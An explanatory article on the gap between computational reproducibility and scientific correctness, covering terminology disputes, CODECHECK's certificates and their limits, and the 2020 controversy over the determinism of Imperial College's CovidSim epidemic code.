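# Rerunning research code: computational reproducibility versus scientific correctness

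## The difference between a reproducible result and a correct one

A published result is computationally reproducible if running the same code on the same data produces it again. Most research now uses software at some point. For example, a survey analyst cleans a file and fits a regression, an epidemiologist simulates an outbreak, and a physicist solves equations on a grid. The article reports the resulting numbers, and a reader who wants to check them needs the data and the program. Running the original code on the original data and comparing the output with the published results is called a rerun (some writers say re-execution).

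The idea of computational reproducibility goes back to Jon Claerbout, a Stanford geophysicist who processed seismic recordings. According to Barba (2018), in *Terminologies for Reproducible Research*, from at least 1990 he required students to leave a thesis in such a state that a colleague could rebuild its figures with a single command. Peng and Hicks (2020), in *Reproducible Research*, describe this mainly as a way for a laboratory to pass its work on to its own members, who otherwise lost much time recreating it. Claerbout and a co-author also remarked in 1992 that judging reproducibility no longer took an expert, since "a clerk can do it" (quoted in Plesser, 2018, *Reproducibility vs. Replicability*). A clerk usually cannot judge whether a result is true, so reproducibility can hardly be the same thing as truth. The two have become easy to confuse because researchers now also use reruns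 as a kind of audit of published work.

### Separate questions about one paper

A reader can ask several questions about a single number reported in an article, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the next.

| Term | Question about the paper | What the checker works with |
|---|---|---|
| Computational reproducibility | Do the same data and the same code give the reported results again? | The authors' data and code |
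| Robustness | Does the result survive other reasonable analytical choices? | The same data, a changed analysis |
| Independent rebuild | Does new code, written from the published description, give the result? | The description, without the original code |
| Replicability | Does the result appear again in new data? | Newly collected data |
| Scientific correctness | Is the claim true of the thing it is about, within its stated uncertainty? | Any evidence that bears on the claim |

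Researchers have begun to measure reproducibility separately from robustness and replicability. The SCORE programme, with 865 researchers, assessed all three in social and behavioural research, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). Its replicability paper, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), reports that 151 of 274 claims were successfully replicated. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (2026), a study of 110 articles, reports that more than 85% of claims were computationally reproducible but only 72% of statistically significant estimates were robust.

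Success in the first four rows of the table does not guarantee success in the fifth. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), a consensus study that the US Congress requested, states that exact reproducibility does not guarantee a correct computation, and that a successful replication does not guarantee that the original result was correct. One failed replication does not refute the original result either.

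In software, verification can mean checking that code produces the output its authors report, and validation can mean checking that it implements the right method or model for the question. *CODECHECK* (Nüst and Eglen, 2021) describes a system for verification without validation. Its certificate is a public, dated record of what one person ran and which outputs the code produced. Engineers use the same two terms for more demanding checks. *Reproducible Validation and Replication Studies in Nanoscale Physics* (Clementi and Barba, 2020) defines verification as "solving the equations right", which includes accuracy, and validation as comparing the model with the physical world. Clementi and Barba had verified their own program partly by testing it on a silver sphere in a constant electric field, a case with an exact mathematical solution. Rerunning code doesn't provide an independent answer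 like this to compare against, so a program can pass verification in CODECHECK's sense and fail it in theirs.

Rerunning the same code may not reproduce the original output exactly. Many programs use random numbers, so two runs will differ unless both start the random-number generator from the same number, called the seed. Even programs that use no random numbers can return slightly different totals on parallel processors, because the order of adding and rounding can vary. The National Academies regard such outputs as equally credible approximations, and accept a match within a range considered beforehand.

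A coding agent, an AI model that reads files, writes code and runs it with little supervision, can also carry out the rerun. In an AI scientist system, AI models choose a question, run the experiments and write the paper, so there may be no human author who remembers a step that the files leave out.

### Conflicting uses of "reproducible" and "replicable"

The meanings of "reproduce" and "replicate" are reversed in some fields. Barba's catalogue sorts authors into three groups: those who use the words interchangeably, as political scientists long did; those who follow Claerbout, for whom "reproduce" means running the original code and "replicate" means doing a new study; and those who reverse Claerbout's meanings. Barba finds the first outright swap in a 2009 workshop paper on machine learning by Drummond, who justified it only by saying "I think it reasonable."

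The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which puts badges on articles whose results others have confirmed, adopted the swapped meanings in 2016. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) exchanged the two definitions to match other fields but left existing badges unchanged. An ACM "Results Replicated" badge from early 2020 therefore means that another team used the authors' materials, while one from late 2020 means that the team built its own.

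Definitions differ in other ways too. *Sustainable computational science* (Rougier, Hinsen and colleagues, 2017) uses "replicate" to mean writing new software from a published description, with no new data required. *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility* defines reproducibility as agreement with replication studies, which is close to what others call replicability. From here on, "reproducible" has the National Academies' sense of same data and same code, "replicable" always involves new data, and "independent rebuild" means what Rougier and colleagues call replication.

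### Four ages

A file lists the ages of four participants as 34, 41, 45 and 99, where 99 means "missing". The script averages all four values and prints 54.75, which the article reports as the mean age. The mean of the three known ages is 40.

Anyone who reruns this script next year on another computer will get a mean age of 54.75, exactly as in the paper. That figure is almost fifteen years too high because the script treats 99, the code for a missing answer, as an age. A programmer who rebuilds the script from the phrase "mean age of participants" and uses the same file will also get 54.75. A team that collects new data with the same missing-answer code and the same script may well find another inflated mean and call the result replicated. A robustness check does a little better, since the column's median is 43 and the gap between 43 and 54.75 ought to make someone look. The sure way to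 find the error is to open the file and look up 99 in the codebook.

How much, then, should a match move a reader's belief? Bayes' rule gives an answer once there are numbers to put in, and the numbers here are invented. Suppose that before any check the reader thinks the result has a 0.6 probability of being right. Suppose a rerun matches the paper with probability 0.95 if the result is right, and with probability 0.80 if it is wrong. After a match,

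P(right | match) = (0.95 × 0.6) / (0.95 × 0.6 + 0.80 × 0.4) = 0.57 / 0.89 ≈ 0.64.

After a failed rerun,

P(right | no match) = (0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.20 × 0.4) = 0.03 / 0.11 ≈ 0.27.

In this calculation, a match raises the probability that the result is correct by four percentage points, while a failure lowers it by thirty-three. Peng and Hicks likewise write that running a process and seeing the expected output "produces very little new information."

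How much a match should raise belief depends on the 0.80, the chance that a wrong result still matches. One way to arrive at that value is to assume that an error inside the data or the code, like the 99, leaves the chance of a match at 0.95, while an error between the code and the printed page, such as a mistyped number, always prevents a match. The 0.80 then implies that about one wrong result in six has its error between code and page. In a field with no errors of that second kind, a match would leave belief at exactly 0.6. Rerunning a script that has already matched once adds almost no evidence, because it will match again whether the result is right or wrong.

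An independent rebuild should be better evidence that a result is correct, since Rougier and colleagues argue that two separate implementations are unlikely to agree if either contains a serious mistake. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a rebuild matches with probability 0.90 when the result is right and 0.30 when it is wrong. A match would then raise the reader's probability that the result is right from 0.6 to about 0.82. The four ages suggest that 0.30 may be too low when both programmers start from the same file.

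### What a rerun leaves alone and what it tests

A rerun holds four things fixed, and so cannot test them:

- *The data.* If an interviewer wrote down 45 for someone aged 54, the script reads 45 each time.
- *The method.* The script takes a mean whether or not a mean is the right summary.
- *The assumptions.* Even the corrected figure of 40 rests on one if the authors offer it as the mean age of the group, namely that the person with no recorded age is much like the other three. If that person is 80, the mean of the four is 50.
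- *The choice of what to report.* If the authors tried twenty comparisons and printed one, the rerun returns that one.

A rerun does test whether the record of the work is complete and whether the printed numbers come from it. Rougier and colleagues list the slips that a successful rerun rules out, including mistyped parameters, the wrong input file, and an unintended software version. A rerun also quickly exposes missing files and undocumented steps. Suppose the ages paper's author had noticed the 99, deleted it by hand, printed the correct 40, and archived the old file. The rerun would return 54.75 and fail, although the published number was right. The 0.05 in the calculation represents cases like this, and a reader who took the failure as proof of a wrong result would be mistaken.

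Such failures are common. The National Academies found that several systematic attempts to reproduce computational results had failed more than half the time, mostly because the original papers left out details of data, code or workflow. The *American Journal of Political Science* arranged for university staff to rerun the analyses in its articles before publication, which took about eight hours per article. Only 8 of the first 116 articles were reproduced on the first attempt. Rougier and colleagues cite a study by Collberg and others in which the researchers could run the software for 102 of 515 computer science papers, but did not check whether the code was correct.

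### Leek and Peng's argument, and the reply

In their commentary *Reproducible Research Can Still Be Wrong*, Leek and Peng (2015) argue that available data and code are not enough for a reader to trust a study's analysis, because the analysis must also be done correctly. A fully reproducible analysis can still omit a variable that affects both cause and effect (confounding), follow a poor study design, or mishandle missing data.

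Leek and Peng compare bad analysis to a disease. Reproducibility speeds up diagnosis and treatment, because referees and editors can find the faulty study sooner and reject it. But referees often lack the time and training, the number of submissions keeps growing, and by then someone has already done the bad study. Peng (2015), in *Is Reproducibility as Effective as Disclosure?*, objects mainly to this timing, since reproducibility enters at the end of the research process. Leek and Peng would put the effort into prevention instead, by training many more analysts and by running experiments to learn which statistical methods and software work reliably when people with only basic training use them.

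Nobody can find an error in an analysis they cannot reconstruct. Peng (2015), in the magazine *Significance*, discusses a well-known economic analysis of public debt and growth. Herndon, Ash and Pollin found that its spreadsheet had accidentally left out a few countries and, more seriously, that an unusual weighting had produced the apparent threshold in the relation between debt and growth. Rerunning the spreadsheet would have reproduced both faults. They were found because other people could examine how the calculation was done.

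When Clementi and Barba tried to match another group's published simulations of silicon carbide nanostructures, some of the resonances agreed and others did not. They had almost no information about the original simulations, so they could not explain the difference, and either group might have been wrong. Donoho and colleagues, whom Barba quotes, had pointed out in 2009 that disagreeing programs can be reconciled only if both groups have kept their code and data and someone compares them in detail.

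The reply seems right, and Leek and Peng concede most of it when they grant that reproducibility speeds diagnosis. But it only defends access to the code and data and someone's willingness to read them. It gives no extra weight to a rerun matching the published result, since, as Peng and Hicks point out, a person can run code on a dataset without looking at either.

The case of Anil Potti's cancer research shows how much work it can take to check an analysis. A 2006 study by Potti and colleagues, since retracted, described genetic signatures that were supposed to predict which patients would respond to chemotherapy. Keith Baggerly, Kevin Coombes and Jing Wang could reproduce the published results from the available data only by deliberately putting errors into their own analysis, which is how they worked out what the original team had done. Without a clean package of code and data, finding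 the errors was very laborious but still possible. The critics' first letter appeared about a year after the study, and the retraction took years more. Peng and Hicks estimate that a proper package might have brought the letter forward by a few months.

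## CODECHECK and its certificates

CODECHECK aims to make working packages of code and data an ordinary part of publishing. Such a package might have saved the critics of Potti's study a few months. In a CODECHECK, someone outside the research team runs a paper's code and publishes a record of the run. Daniel Nüst, then a geoinformatics researcher at the University of Münster, and Stephen Eglen of the University of Cambridge started the project in 2019 with a small grant from Mozilla.

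Nüst and Eglen started CODECHECK because, as they wrote in their original project plan, reviewers rarely check research code and authors rarely share it. They cited a study of 300 papers from 2016 and 2017 in the *Journal of Computational Physics*, which encourages sharing. Only 5.6% of the papers had code or data available. Authors more often promise data "upon reasonable request", and their laboratories then lose the files. The editor Tsuyoshi Miyakawa once asked for the raw data behind 41 manuscripts before sending them to review. According to Nüst and Eglen, authors withdrew 21 of the manuscripts, and the journal rejected 19 of the other 20 after peer review.

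CODECHECK's founders first planned to build a cloud platform that would run the code and archive a snapshot of each run. According to the project page, they dropped this plan because a platform is expensive to run and does not by itself change how authors, editors and reviewers work. They settled on a procedure that needs a person, a suitable computer and some free websites.

### Six steps and five principles

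Nüst and Eglen call the person who runs the code a codechecker. Their example workflow has six steps:

1. The author submits the manuscript to a publisher together with the code and data, ideally with instructions that a colleague has already tried.
2. The publisher finds a codechecker, much as it finds peer reviewers, except that the codechecker and the author talk to each other directly.
3. The codechecker follows the instructions, runs the code and looks at whether some or all of the paper's results come out. If something breaks, the author repairs it and the codechecker tries again, until the run succeeds or the codechecker concludes that the work is not reproducible.
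4. The codechecker writes the certificate, which explains how the code ran and includes copies of the figures or tables that it produced. The codechecker can also recommend improvements.
5. The codechecker deposits the certificate, the code and the data on Zenodo, a public archive, unless size, licence or sensitivity prevents it. The deposit and the paper may also carry a badge.
6. The publisher gives the certificate to the editors and reviewers, or publishes it with links to the paper, and credits the codechecker.

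A check usually takes two to five hours, including the time to write and publish the certificate. This excludes computing time, which took days for some papers.

Publishers can place the check before peer review, after acceptance, or after publication. A journal that requires a certificate before peer review can reject a paper whose code does not run. A check after acceptance can only add some merit to a paper that will be published anyway. Nüst and Eglen least favour a check after publication because it does the least to change how people publish.

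The workflow follows five principles. First, codecheckers "record but don't investigate or fix", so if the instructions are unclear, the codechecker reports this and waits for the author. Second, communication between people takes priority over automation, which the founders think invites gaming and can hide important details. Third, codecheckers receive public credit for their work. Fourth, there must be enough material for someone else to audit the computation. Fifth, code and data are open by default, and the scheme is "transitional", since peer review may one day absorb it.

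The founders keep to the rule against investigating throughout their paper, except in the caption to their workflow diagram, where they compare codecheckers to detectives who "investigate and record".

Nüst and Eglen think one codechecker per paper is enough, unless publication depends on the outcome. They argue that checking is mostly factual, and that code "usually harbours systematic and repeatable mistakes", which makes it easier to audit than laboratory work done by hand. That is true, but a rerun repeats the same mistakes and so misses many of them. They put a codechecker's skill with the programming language ahead of knowledge of the field, because software problems stop more checks than difficulty judging a figure. A codechecker chosen this way may not notice an implausible value.

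### The limits that the founders state

A codecheck covers only what Nüst and Eglen call the "mechanics" of a computation. It verifies that the code produces its output but does not validate the method. A code reviewer reads the program, which takes more time than a codecheck, and the founders leave that work to groups such as rOpenSci and the *Journal of Open Source Software*. A statistical reviewer, whom some biomedical journals employ, judges whether the statistical methods are appropriate. A codechecker with the time and expertise may examine the work as closely as either reviewer, or advise the editor to order a full code review, but the certificate requires neither. The script that averaged a missing-value code of 99 into a list of ages would earn a certificate even though its mean age of 54.75 is wrong.

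CODECHECK does not require the outputs to be identical to the paper's, because chance and the operating system can both change them. Nüst and Eglen ask only that "the code runs and generates output files that the author claims", and the codechecker may comment on visible differences. The National Academies would have the checker consider an acceptable range of differences beforehand, but CODECHECK does not set one.

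CODECHECK's founders acknowledge that someone could cheat. For example, an author could write a script that computes nothing and copies finished figures from a hidden folder into the output folder. The figures would match the published ones, so a codechecker who followed the instructions without reading the script would have no reason to object.

Nüst and Eglen defend this approach by comparing the codechecker to a forensic photographer, who captures details so that an investigator can study them later. According to the project page, codecheckers "take the pictures at a crime scene, they do not hunt the criminal." Because the code and data are in an open archive, anyone can look for errors in them, perhaps with methods that do not exist yet. Nüst and Eglen compare this to storing athletes' blood samples so that a more sensitive test can detect doping later. They also hope that knowing their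 code will be public will keep authors from cheating.

The defence is a good one for the deposit. A dated copy of the code stops anyone from quietly changing it after a dispute begins, and one would have helped Potti's critics. But anti-doping authorities have the staff and the duty to retest old samples, whereas CODECHECK gives nobody the job of reopening old deposits. If an author leaves out part of the code, a later investigator cannot examine that part, although a careful certificate will at least record that it is missing.

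### Certificate 2020-012, from top to bottom

One certificate records such a gap, and the founders use it as their annotated example. In *CODECHECK certificate 2020-012*, Eglen (2020) describes a rerun of the code for Imperial College London's Report 23, in which Juliette Unwin and colleagues estimated the spread of COVID-19 in each US state.

The header names the paper, its authors, the codechecker and the code repository. It gives the date of the check as 14 June 2020 and the version as the second, of 28 May. A certificate covers only the version named in its header, and Unwin's team later revised the work for a journal. Nüst and Eglen mention this paper as one that needed checking again after changes during peer review. Eglen also notes that the code came from the same codebase as an earlier check, certificate 2020-011, so much of the setup was already done.

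In the summary, Eglen reports that the key findings were reproducible and the results "qualitatively similar" to those in the manuscript. The repository contained all the key datasets, and its code regenerated figures 4 to 8. It had no code for figures 1 to 3, and Eglen did not attempt all the figures in the appendix. The absolute values differed from the published ones, which Eglen attributes to randomness in the analysis. Some figures also had a different layout because the authors had edited the published versions after the program drew them. In the published figure 4, for example, the states are ordered by R, the average number of people whom one infected person infects.

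A list of thirteen output files follows the summary. Figures 6 and 8 have five files each, one for each of five states. Each entry includes the file's name, its size and the figure to compare it with, but not whether the file matched the figure.

According to the codechecker's notes, the software environment from the earlier check lacked some packages, two of which needed system libraries that an administrator had to install. A first attempt at the full model failed because Eglen had an old version of rstan, a statistical modelling package, and upgrading it solved the problem. A short test version of the program then ran in 41 minutes, and the full version took 17 hours. Eglen did not change the authors' code, which is consistent with the rule against fixing things.

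Five pages of regenerated figures follow, then thanks to the Imperial team for answering questions and a standard warning that a codecheck "does not check whether the original computation analysis is correct". The certificate ends with a list of the software versions on Eglen's machine.

The match established that the deposited code and data produce figures much like figures 4 to 8 of the report. It is harder to tell how closely they match, because the certificate neither shows the old figures beside the new ones nor compares them numerically. Eglen's explanation of the differences is very likely right, but a single run cannot confirm it. A second run would have shown how much the program's output varies between runs, but it would have taken another 17 hours. If the authors had fixed the random seed, most of the difference should have vanished.

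The certificate does not show whether the model describes the epidemic well. To test that, someone could rebuild the model from its description, or vary its assumptions and see how much the estimates of R change. Figure 8 plots deaths under different scenarios, so the model could also be tested against the deaths recorded in the following months.

### One badge for different checks

Eglen compared the figures in certificate 2020-012 closely enough to notice that the states were in a different order, but it is less clear that a codechecker has to do this. In slides from April 2026, CODECHECK's founders, Nüst and Eglen, write that they check whether the code generates the expected number of output files, and that "the contents of those output files are not checked", though others can see them. CODECHECK's slides for a 2019 conference have the same wording, so this is not a recent relaxation.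 Yet the 2026 slides also summarize the process in six steps, in which Nüst and Eglen write a report only once "our results match your results".

Institutions that run the checks tend to promise the stricter version. 4TU.ResearchData, a data and software repository for four Dutch universities, offers codechecks with the Digital Competence Centre at TU Delft, one of the four. According to its service page, the check covers whether the code runs and "successfully reproduces the key results", but not scientific correctness or code quality. The *codecheck short presentation* from ITC, the University of Twente's geo-information faculty, lists two questions about the code, "Executable? Same results?", and has the codechecker record any differences. TU Delft's *DCC CODECHECK* (2025), an announcement to researchers, goes further by offering an appointment with a staff member who will "review your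 code", which CODECHECK's founders say a codechecker does not do.

In the Research Data Alliance's *P22 Asynchronous Discussion*, Eglen explains that codecheckers test whether they can generate the same outputs as in the manuscript, "for some definition of 'same'".

Suppose a rerun of Report 23 had produced all thirteen files but given an R of 2.1 for Washington state, where the paper printed 1.2. If only the number of output files mattered, Eglen could have issued the certificate and left readers to spot the discrepancy in the regenerated figure. Under 4TU.ResearchData's description, the codechecker would have had to go back to the authors. A codechecker who only counts files will miss even the mismatches between code and paper that a rerun can reveal.

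Both versions of the check can end in the same green badge, with a tick and the words "code works". Nüst and Eglen deliberately kept it plain. They concede that a badge reduces the check to a yes or no and may confuse readers about how much was checked, but they value the recognition it brings to authors. In 4TU.ResearchData's *CODECHECK in Practice* (2025), a report on the Delft pilot, the badge means that the code "runs as expected and produces the published results". The certificate is called a "certificate of executable computation" on CODECHECK's home page and a "Certificate of Reproducible Computation" on 4TU.ResearchData's service page.

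Nüst and Eglen, the founders of CODECHECK, think that a completed check "certainly warrants" the Association for Computing Machinery's badge for functional code and data, but that the association's "Results Reproduced" badge goes beyond what a codecheck covers. They therefore do not take "code works" to mean that the published results were reproduced.

The badge also hides other differences. Certificate 2020-018 used a demonstration subset of the data and certificate 2020-019 a subsample, and Nüst and Eglen recommend a small "toy" example for papers that would need days of computing. A pass on such an example shows that the program runs, but not that the full dataset gives the printed numbers. In every such case the details are in the free text of the certificate, which the badge links to, so the certificate is worth reading.

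Authors may not mind ambiguity about what a certificate means. Eduard Klapwijk, who was setting up codechecks at a Dutch university, had a brain-imaging study checked and cited the certificate in the published paper. In *My experience of getting codechecked*, Klapwijk (2025) calls the kind of reproducibility that the check covers "actually quite basic", a minimum that good research must meet, but also thinks the check gives "a nice extra boost to the credibility" of the work.

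### The register and the journals

CODECHECK lists its certificates in a public register. The 2021 paper described 25, and the project had completed 51 checks by August 2022 (CODECHECK, 2022). The numbering restarts each year and reached at least 020 in 2024. CODECHECK's GitHub page shows a certificate 2026-019. If the project skipped no numbers and finished every numbered check, the register now holds at least 90 certificates, not counting any from 2023, 2025 or the last months of 2022. That is still a tiny fraction of the papers that rely on code.

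Journals have been slow to adopt CODECHECK. Some, including *GigaScience* and *eLife*, have worked with the project on single papers. In June 2025 CODECHECK carried out its first check for *Lifecycle Journal*, a new journal that uses it as one of several evaluation services. A Dutch project that ran from March 2024 to February 2025 aimed to check at least 50 articles and, according to CODECHECK, to reach an agreement with journal editors on routine checks. Since April 2025 the team has been developing a plugin for Open Journal Systems, a program that many independent journals use to manage submissions, and looking for journals to try it. In the slides of April 2026, Nüst and Eglen still list "embedding into journal workflows" among the next steps.

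AGILE, a conference series on geographic information science, reviews the reproducibility of its accepted full papers every year and enters the results in the CODECHECK register. TU Delft began offering checks to its own researchers in autumn 2024, but few asked for one. The university then partnered with the repository 4TU.ResearchData, so that authors who deposit software there are invited to have it checked. The repository reported that three publications had passed by June 2025. Eglen would like an independent organisation with full-time codecheckers, funded by subscriptions from journals or institutions.

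### Certificates without refusals

All 25 checks in the 2021 paper succeeded. In the 2026 slides, Eglen lists common errors, such as hard-coded file paths and missing libraries, and adds, "touch wood, I have yet to fail in a reproduction."

The 25 certificates were not a random sample of research. Three tested code that the project had written to recreate classic neuroscience papers, and another three tested reimplementations that had already appeared in *ReScience C*, a journal that publishes only replications and has a third party check them. Five concerned COVID-19 models that the project sought out or found through its community, including Imperial's CovidSim (certificate 2020-010). Six came from the AGILE conference. Under AGILE's *Reproducibility Review and Guidelines*, the conference publishes a review only if the reproduction at least partly succeeds, so a failed attempt would not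 have reached the list.

The register shows the AGILE papers that were reproduced at least in part, but not the rest. Reproducible AGILE, the group that runs these reviews, reports that 9 of 15 accepted papers were at least partly reproducible in 2021, when Nüst chaired the committee. Its *Reproducible Research @ AGILE '24* gives 8 of 14 for 2024, which brings the total to 17 of 29, or 59%. The other 12 are not all failures of code, because some papers are conceptual and have nothing to run, as its *Reproducible Research @ AGILE '25* points out. The register's main file has columns for the certificate's number, its repository, the type of check, the venue and the discussion thread, but none for the outcome.

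In 2021 CODECHECK's founders, Nüst and Eglen, wrote that they had no process for recording a failed reproduction because they had not needed one, and recommended sharing unsuccessful attempts only with the authors. They argue that a failed check does not mean the research is bad, and that public failures might frighten authors out of sharing code at all. The first point is right, and the second is plausible, especially for a scheme that relies on volunteers on both sides. But the second is a reason only for not naming papers. A project can publish how many checks it began and how many it completed without naming any, as AGILE roughly does.

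What, then, is a certificate worth if nobody is refused one? Take the invented reader from the earlier calculation, who gives a result a 0.6 probability of being right. If every paper that enters the process leaves with a certificate, right and wrong results both receive one with probability 1, and

P(right | certificate) = (1 × 0.6) / (1 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.4) = 0.6.

The certificate has not changed the reader's estimate that the result is right. Now suppose that right results pass with probability 0.65 and wrong ones with probability 0.50, which gives an overall pass rate of 0.59, close to AGILE's. A pass would then raise the probability that the result is right from 0.60 to 0.39 / 0.59, or about 0.66. The figures 0.65 and 0.50 are guesses, but a pass counts as evidence only if right results pass more often than wrong ones, which requires that some papers fail.

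A CODECHECK certificate works better as a record of repairs than as an exam result. The codechecker and the author go back and forth until the code runs, so even if all the certified code runs in the end, much of it may have failed at the first attempt, as happened at the *American Journal of Political Science*. The repairs are useful whether or not the paper's conclusion is right. Someone who doubts the state estimates in Report 23 can start from code that ran in June 2020 and a list of the packages it needs. For figures 1 to 3, they would have to write to the authors.

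## The 2020 dispute over the CovidSim code

About two weeks before Eglen reran the code for Report 23, he certified CovidSim, a far more famous program from Imperial College London. The epidemiologist Neil Ferguson and his team had used an earlier version for Report 9, a study that helped persuade the British government to lock the country down in March 2020. By the time Eglen ran CovidSim, programmers and newspaper columnists had been attacking the code for weeks. Some complained that nobody could get the same numbers twice, and others doubted that such untidy code could give trustworthy projections at all. A rerun can test only the first complaint, but many people on both sides treated the two as one.

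### CovidSim and Report 9

CovidSim is an individual-based simulation, which means it tracks each simulated person separately. It first creates an artificial population, groups it into households and assigns people to schools and workplaces. Then it simulates an epidemic, using random numbers to determine who infects whom and how ill each person becomes. Users can switch on measures such as school closures and compare the resulting deaths and hospital admissions. A run for the whole UK needs about 20 gigabytes of memory, according to *COVID sim*, Imperial College London's public page for the code.

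Ferguson wrote the original program to study influenza pandemics. *Better software, better COVID-19 research* (2020), from EPCC, Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, reprints a tweet in which he described the code as "thousands of lines of undocumented C" that he had written more than 13 years earlier. By 2020 the program had grown to about 15,000 lines in a single file.

In Report 9, dated 16 March 2020, Ferguson's team projected 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if the epidemic ran unchecked. Roland Salmon quotes these figures in a letter to the *BMJ* responding to a study of the model by Rice, Wynne and colleagues (2020), *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019*. Ferguson's team also compared ways of slowing the virus and concluded that only suppression was viable, meaning measures strong enough that each infected person infects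 fewer than one other on average. Suppression would require at least social distancing by the whole population, home isolation of cases, and the closure of schools and universities.

The Imperial team did not publish the code with Report 9. According to The Spectator Australia, Ferguson said that it was largely undocumented and would make little sense to outsiders. Programmers from Microsoft and GitHub, a code-sharing site, then helped Imperial clean it up, as did the video game programmer John Carmack. The cleaned-up program, in several C++ files, appeared on GitHub in late April. In *Accuracy of COVID modeling code*, a mailing-list exchange about safety-critical software, Rob (2020) dated the earliest public change to 22 April, more than five weeks after the report. The version that had produced Report 9 stayed private.

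### The critics and the replies

The most repeated criticism appeared on 6 May on Lockdown Sceptics, a website opposed to the lockdown. It was written under the pseudonym "Sue Denim" by someone who reported 30 years of writing software, eight of them at Google. Denim's main charge in *Code Review of Ferguson's Model* (2020) was that the program could give very different results from the same starting seed and settings. Denim argued that this made it unusable for science, and that even the original code might not reproduce Report 9's numbers. Denim also complained of missing tests and unexplained formulas, such as a calculation of how fast the virus spreads in different places that leaves out hotels without saying why. Denim wanted journals to retract every paper based on the code, and suggested defunding academic epidemiology and leaving the work to insurers.

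The press took up the attack. On 17 May a comment piece in The Sunday Telegraph, *Imperial's programming could go down as the most devastating software mistake* (2020), compared the code with the faulty line that led to the destruction of the unmanned spacecraft Mariner 1 in 1962. Michael Wooldridge, who heads Oxford's computer science department, writes in a guest post for Communications of the ACM that software quality had become a political weapon. He quotes another newspaper report that called the code "a buggy mess", and adds that the Member of Parliament David Davis questioned the "secret and potentially flawed calculations".

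Carmack, whom Denim had cited for the suggestion that some of the code looked like an automatic translation from Fortran, gave a more favourable account of it. In four posts, which a forum member copied in full into boomzilla's thread *COVID-19 CovidSim Model*, he also wrote that the code "fared a lot better" under analysis tools than much modern code. He and others found and fixed bugs, but generally in parts of the program that the runs did not use. Because Carmack had worked on the code for weeks, his account is good evidence against "buggy mess", but it is weaker evidence for the projections. Analysis tools detect errors that would be wrong in any program, such as reading past the end of a list, and do not check whether the infection rate in a school is sensible.

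Wooldridge accepts much of the criticism of the code's style: it had few comments, was one enormous file, and was written in C, a language poorly suited to this kind of model. He calls these complaints in some sense superficial, along with the complaint that assumptions were buried in the code. Calling buried assumptions superficial seems too generous, because nobody can dispute an assumption they can't find. He treats the charge that the same seed gave different results as more fundamental. About seven months into the pandemic, he judged that later analysis had found no fundamental flaw, and that the code was "not pretty" but not therefore wrong.

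### Seeds, extra draws and racing threads

To judge Denim's main charge, readers need to know how programs generate random numbers. A formula computes each number from the one before. For example, a simple rule might multiply the last number by 5, add 3, and keep the remainder after dividing by 16. Starting from a seed of 7, this rule always gives 6, 1, 8, 11, 10 and so on. Real generators use much larger numbers, but the same seed still gives the same sequence.

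Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal each meet an infected person, and the program infects anyone who draws a number below 7. Ann draws 6, Ben draws 1 and Cal draws 8, so Ann and Ben fall ill. With a seed of 8, the rule gives 11, 10 and 5 instead, and only Cal falls ill. Modellers want this variation because chance affects real outbreaks too. They run the program with many seeds and look at the average and spread of the results. Imperial College London instructs users to do this in the notes it published with the code.

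Suppose a programmer adds an option to save the population in a file, and saving it uses up one random number. With the seed back at 7, Ann draws 1, Ben draws 8 and Cal draws 11, so only Ann falls ill. Every later draw will differ too. This is a bug, because the option has nothing to do with disease but changes the epidemic. The program is still deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same output. Anyone who switches the option on and starts from 7 will find that only Ann is ill.

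Threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time on different processor cores, can cause non-determinism in the strict sense. CovidSim used threads when assigning people to schools and workplaces. In the GitHub discussion *The codebase is deterministic*, a programmer with the username tomgreen66 (2020) pointed out that these threads could interfere with each other. The following example simplifies the code quoted in that discussion.

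Ann, Ben, Cal and Dee are on a list of people in one neighbourhood who have no workplace yet. One thread is assigning a worker to a bakery and has drawn the random number 0.5, while another is assigning a worker to a bank and has drawn 0.3. Each thread multiplies its number by the count of people still on the list, rounds down, skips that many names and takes the next person. The last person on the list then moves into the gap.

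- *The bakery's thread goes first.* 0.5 × 4 = 2, so it skips two names and takes Cal. Dee moves into Cal's place, which leaves Ann, Ben and Dee. For the bank, 0.3 × 3 = 0.9, which rounds down to 0, so the bank gets Ann.
- *The bank's thread goes first.* 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, so it skips one name and takes Ben. The list is now Ann, Dee, Cal. For the bakery, 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it skips one name and gets Dee.

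Both runs used the same seeds and drew the same random numbers, but they grouped different people together at work, which changed who could infect whom. The groupings depended on a race condition: the order in which threads ran varied with tiny timing differences that no seed controls.

### Which problems were bugs

Weshinsley, one of the program's maintainers, accepted in the same discussion that the races were real but argued that they did no harm, because both sets of workplaces follow the same rules and are equally good random samples. The race also occurred only when the program first built the network of people and places. Later runs loaded the saved network and gave the same results when they used the same seeds and number of threads. The number of threads matters because each thread has its own random-number generator.

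Tomgreen66 was not fully convinced and suspected a slight bias, because a thread might choose someone using a count that another thread had just lowered. Tomgreen66 also asked how anyone could know that a change elsewhere in the code had altered the results if the results varied anyway. This second objection is stronger, and it applies even if the race is statistically harmless. The team first defended the race as a trade-off for speed. Later in May they made that part of the program run on a single thread and reported no significant change in the results, which supports the view that the race had been harmless. They also renamed the discussion *The codebase is deterministic*.

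Denim's main example had a different cause. A team at the University of Edinburgh had switched on an option that stored data tables in a faster format, and found that the projections changed by around 80,000 deaths after 80 days. Imperial first replied that small differences of this sort were acceptable in a random model and would disappear on a single thread, but the difference remained when the Edinburgh team tried this. Imperial then found that a change to the code had stopped the program from switching to a second pair of seeds once the network was ready. The switch had been there to keep the epidemic the same however the network was made.

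This was the same kind of bug as in the toy example, where an option that should have no effect shifts the random numbers. Holsti (2020) also pointed out in an online discussion among users of the Ada programming language that this was an error in the program but not non-determinism. Denim's diagnosis and Imperial's first explanation were both wrong, but Denim was right that the team had broken something without noticing.

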